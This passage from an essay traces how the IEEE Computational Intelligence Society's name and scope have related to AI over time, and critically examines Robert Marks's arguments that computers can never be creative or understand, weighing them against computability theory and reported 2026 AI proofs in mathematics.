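The society's official scope has hardly changed since 1991. The version on the IEEE Boston section's site still refers to "biologically and linguistically motivated computational paradigms" and lists the same methods. The society's mission statement on the website of the 2027 neural networks conference, IJCNN's *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society (CIS)*, is much broader. The stated mission is to advance computational intelligence for the benefit of humanity and the natural world, with no mention of specific methods. The neural networks conference still joins the World Congress every other year,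 according to the International Neural Network Society's *International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) Past Conferences*.

The change is larger in the journals. The one Marks edited is now *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* and covers deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation each have their own journal. But by 2022 the society's list of publications also included *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*, a title that would have been hard to imagine there in 1993.

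That list appears beside *AI by Any Other Name* (Keller, 2022), a column by the society's president at the time. Keller recalled that when the society took its present name, the distinction between CI and AI made perfect sense to him, because AI used symbols and CI used numbers. He changed his mind after finding the 1955 proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence", written for the Dartmouth conference. It already included neural networks among its subjects, and Marvin Minsky was one of its four authors. The sharp contrast in the editorial's title therefore fits the AI of the 1970s and 1980s better than the field's original plan.

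Keller described the relationship between CI and AI with a joke from fuzzy mathematics. In a fuzzy partition, something's degrees of membership in each group must add up to 1, so a method that belonged 0.7 to CI could belong only 0.3 to AI. Keller preferred a possibilistic partition, which has no such limit, so a neural network can belong fully to both. A few years earlier, members of the society had tried to define the boundary but reached no consensus. Some thought the fields were separate, some that one contained the other, and many that they overlapped to some degree. Keller advised against getting too hung up on names: "We are the CIS, but we are also the society of AI".

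Others in the society have since tied computational intelligence more closely to AI. The February 2025 issue of the society's magazine opened with an editorial by Chuan-Kang Ting called "Driving AI Innovation Through Computational Intelligence", according to researchr's listing. Min Jiang, a professor of artificial intelligence at Xiamen University in China, has been the magazine's editor since January 2026, according to Knowledgespeak's *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society appoints Min Jiang as Editor-in-Chief*. On its page about the field, IEEE now calls computational intelligence "a branch of artificial intelligence", the position Bezdek took in 1992.

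## Marks's later statements and his skepticism about AI

By the early 2020s, Marks had stopped defending a firm boundary between the fields. In an interview that Mind Matters published in 2022, he said that "artificial intelligence", "computational intelligence" and "machine intelligence" all "basically mean the same thing today", at least in the media. The Beatrice Institute (2021), a Christian think tank, had released the interview as a podcast a few months earlier, in December.

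Marks was recalling events from almost thirty years earlier. The surviving emails support his account of how the council's leaders chose the name, but not his claim that they chose it to separate themselves from the AI of Minsky and Papert. The closest support for that motive is his greeting in the program of the 1994 congress.

Marks did not mention that Bezdek had proposed the name, and he was vague about dates. In the fuller version of the interview, Beatrice Institute's *Transcript for Episode 47*, he put the revival of neural networks "maybe a decade" after *Perceptrons*. In his own history, he dates it to 1986, seventeen years after the book.

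More recently, Marks has said that his side won the rivalry. In *A Dose of Engineering Realism Over AI Hype*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future, he spoke with Donald Wunsch, a neural network engineer at Missouri University of Science and Technology. Wunsch recalled that the "kingpins of AI" had wanted to cut off funding for neural networks. He didn't think their work was garbage, but he thought they were wrong to dismiss neural network research as garbage. "We won," he said, and Marks agreed, "We did win." This victory helps explain why Marks no longer needs the old distinction, since most people who say "AI" now mean neural networks.

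### What Marks thinks no computer can do

Marks is now mainly concerned with the boundary between computers and people. He directs the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which produces Mind Matters. The institute is best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that a designing mind best explains certain features of life.

Marks makes his main argument in his book *Non-Computable You*. In *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable*, an excerpt from the book's first chapter, Marks (2022) starts by defining an algorithm as a step-by-step set of instructions. He argues that computers can only carry out algorithms, so if some human capacities are not algorithmic, no computer will ever have them.

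Marks's 2023 *Salvo* magazine article "Cannot Compute" gives mathematical examples of tasks that no algorithm can perform. One is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in the 1930s. The task is to write a program that can determine whether any other program will eventually stop or run forever.

If H existed, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, either output from H would be wrong, so H cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to many other questions about programs, such as whether a program will ever print the number 3.

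Marks argues that faster machines will not help. According to the Church–Turing thesis, Turing's simple theoretical machine could compute anything a modern computer can, given enough time. In the Beatrice Institute interview, he added the condition that future computers work on the same principle as today's.

Marks then argues that no description of biting into a lemon could give the experience to a man born without taste or smell, and he concludes that nobody could write a program that has the experience either. He uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment to make a similar argument about understanding. In it, a man who reads no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by finding each one in a filing cabinet and copying out the stored answer. The man seems fluent to people outside the room but understands nothing, and Marks thinks no computer understands anything either.

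Marks has remained skeptical as AI has improved. In a January letter offering to lecture for another IEEE society, Marks (2026) called large language models "incredible" but wrote that AI "will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding". He compared these limits to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with only a compass and straightedge.

This argument applies to CI and AI alike because both carry out algorithms. The first bank's expert system applies an investigator's rule, while the second bank's network multiplies, adds and corrects its weights. In Salvo, Marks noted that academics distinguish AI from computational intelligence, but he set the distinction aside because the limits he had in mind are largely those of computers in general.

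Marks's later work on evolutionary computation makes the boundary between computational and artificial intelligence harder to draw. After moving to Baylor University in about 2003, he and the mathematician William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, developed a measure called active information. If a blind search finds a solution with probability p and an evolutionary program finds it with probability q, the active information is log₂(q/p) bits. A program that raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2 therefore has 9 bits of active information, which Marks says the programmer supplied.

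If Marks is right, every evolutionary program that works contains something its programmer knew about the problem. That knowledge sounds much like one of Bezdek's "knowledge tidbits," so Bezdek's distinction would class evolutionary computation, a main branch of CI, as AI. But the formula only measures how much better a program does than chance, not where the improvement came from, so Marks needs a separate argument to credit the programmer.

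### Does the argument work?

Turing's proof is correct, but it does not show that people can do things computers cannot. A short program could check the even numbers above 2 one by one and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who could always tell whether a program stops could settle Goldbach's conjecture at once, yet mathematicians have worked on it for more than 250 years without an answer.

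The lemon example has a different weakness. Marks argues that because nobody can explain an experience, no algorithm could produce it. But nobody could explain why the Chicago police department's neural network picked particular officers, and the network was still running an algorithm. Neural networks are useful largely because they can do things people cannot write down rules for. Marks could answer that the network only produced a list of names, whereas he is talking about what it is like to taste something. That reply is fair, but it defends only his claim about experience and does not help him show that there are jobs AI will never do.

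William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, makes a more general objection in *Will AI Succeed?*, his half of a proposed debate book. He argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking isn't computable, and that no such argument has gained the general acceptance that Turing's has. He therefore sees no logical reason to think that AI won't eventually match human intelligence. His opponent in the book is Selmer Bringsjord, who devised the test of creativity that Marks uses.

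Marks could reply that an argument can be correct without being widely accepted, and that the lack of a proof that minds are not computable does not prove that they are. He could also point to the physicist Roger Penrose for the kind of argument Rapaport asks for. Marks said in his letter that his views echo those of Penrose, who tried to draw a conclusion about people from Turing's result.

In one version of Penrose's argument, a program A never makes a mistake, and it stops only when it has established that the program it is examining would run forever if given its own text. If A is given its own text, it cannot stop, because stopping would mean it had correctly established that it never stops. So A runs forever, which a person can see but A cannot establish. Penrose concluded that no such program could capture everything human mathematicians can see.

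The usual answer is that the person knows A runs forever only if they know that A never makes a mistake. Nobody could easily be sure of this for a program complicated enough to capture all human mathematical reasoning, and human mathematicians make mistakes. So Marks has a philosophical case about minds, but not a theorem like the one about trisecting an angle.

### Did he change his mind after 1994?

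The introduction to the 1994 book seems more optimistic. "We know, with no doubt, that intelligence is achievable," Zurada and colleagues wrote, citing the human brain as evidence. They also compared their field to aviation, which took inspiration from birds.

The 1994 introduction might be describing only imitation. It refers to attempts to "mimic" intelligence, and the book's subtitle is *Imitating Life*. Marks still thinks that AI can imitate a great deal, and calls it "fantastically impressive" in *Non-Computable You*. His criteria for intelligence may have changed more than his expectations of machines, because *Non-Computable You* says that true intelligence needs understanding and creativity, a condition the 1994 introduction does not set.

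But an airplane really does fly, so the comparison with birds suggests more than imitation. The brain's role as evidence is also hard to reconcile with Marks's later view that the mind is more than the brain. In the Beatrice Institute interview, he supported that view by citing operations in which surgeons cut the connection between the brain's two halves to treat epilepsy. He argued that if people were "computers made of meat", the operation should produce two people, yet the patient remains one. In his 2026 letter, he also cited near-death experiences as evidence.

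Marks may have changed his mind, but one sentence by three authors is weak evidence of what he believed in 1994. His religious interests are easier to trace. The introduction begins with scientists such as Newton and Maxwell, who hoped to know the mind of God by studying creation, and presents nature as a source of ideas for engineers. The Salvo article ends with Psalm 139 and treats the limits of AI as evidence that humans are exceptional.

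### "Seductive semantics"

Marks also took up "seductive semantics", Bezdek's 1992 phrase for words that imply more about an algorithm than theory or experiment can support. Bezdek was criticizing the vocabulary of his own field. His examples included "adaptive", "machine learning" and "neural", which was in the title of the journal Marks edited.

In the Beatrice Institute interview, Marks used the phrase mainly against journalists. His example was a headline announcing that a new AI is "self-aware" without defining the term. He said his car beeps when he backs up too close to a wall, so it is aware of its surroundings, but that does not make it self-aware. He admitted that professors also promote their work to attract money.

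Marks introduced the phrase as "what I refer to as seductive semantics" and did not credit Bezdek. He must once have known where it came from, because the 1994 introduction cites the paper. But people rarely give references in conversation, and he may have credited Bezdek elsewhere.

Marks used the term "seductive optics" for packaging that makes a machine look more human than it is. His example was Sophia, a robot with a face and moving lips to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship. By 2023 he was applying the term to the chatbots ChatGPT and Bard, according to Mind Matters (2023). Thirty years after the editorial, he also told *Fortune* magazine that there had "always" been hype around AI, and used the perceptron, an early neural network, as an example of AI.

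### His examples and the AI of 2026

One of Marks's examples in the interview was already out of date. He said that AI had failed for years to solve Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense. In "I can't cut down that tree with this axe because it's too small", the word "it" means the axe. If "thick" replaces "small", "it" means the tree. The meaning of "it" depends on that one word, so a program that always chooses the same noun will get one version wrong.

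Language models trained on such sentences were scoring above 90% on the standard set by 2019, two years before the interview, as Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). This does not damage Marks's main argument, because he had said that AI lacked common sense only "so far", but that it would "never" achieve sentience, creativity or understanding. He could also say that a model that resolves the pronoun is like the man in the Chinese room. But then test results could not show whether a model understands, so the failures he cited would not be evidence that AI lacks understanding.

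Marks's claim about creativity is easier to test, at least in principle. He relies on Bringsjord's Lovelace test, which a program passes only if neither its programmer nor another expert can explain what it did. The Go program AlphaGo once made a clever move that baffled experts, but Marks does not consider the move creative, because AlphaGo was playing Go, as its developers had trained it to do.

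In a podcast conversation with Marks published by Mind Matters (2025), the AI researcher Georgios Mappouras pointed out that someone who built a truly creative program could explain its results by pointing to the design, so the program would fail. Whether a program passes depends largely on what counts as an explanation. If it is enough to say that a program did what its developers trained it to do, no program can pass. If the explanation must account for each particular choice, the Chicago police network arguably passed in 1996.

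Mind Matters' *Is AI Truly Creative?* (2025) offered a clearer standard that August. It lists four famous open problems, including Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and says that solving any of them without human assistance would be "a definitive demonstration of AI creativity". It isn't certain that Marks wrote the article, but the reasoning is close to his.

Fifteen months later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of one of the four, the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that allows a computer to check every step. Independent mathematicians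 confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes Alpöge as writing that he discovered the proof "working with Claude". A skeptic could therefore say that the condition about human assistance was not met. That reply is weaker against a result from May, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mind Matters, in *What AI Has and Hasn't Solved Recently in Math* (2026), described the model as having worked autonomously and asked readers to consider what kind of innovation this was. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI had also helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939.

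Marks gives a better reply in his own 2022 book, where he writes that "all mathematical proofs are algorithmic" because they proceed step by step from axioms. Even finding a proof is algorithmic in principle. A program could list every string of symbols in order of length and check whether each one is a valid proof. If a proof exists, the program would eventually reach it, though this might take far longer than the age of the universe. A machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis would therefore not have done anything non-computable.

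This reply undermines an example in the 2025 article, which gave Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a case of true human creativity. If a machine's proof is no evidence of creativity because proofs are algorithmic, then Wiles's proof is no evidence that people have a non-computable power. The reply also undermines Marks's prediction in Salvo that AI will never write better AI, since doing so would take creativity. A better program is a finite text, like a proof, and none of the theorems he cites prevents a computer from producing one.

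Skepticism based on what AI can currently do is more vulnerable to new results. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) judged that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" and mentioned Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsuccessful at the time. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof. No result of this kind could refute Marks's claim that computers lack inner experience, but for the same reason the claim is little help in predicting what they will be able to do.

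The proof also complicates his point about understanding. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but gave up on a text of more than 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Marks could see this as a huge version of Searle's room, where the symbols are correct but nobody inside understands them. But mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, even though they do not yet understand why either.
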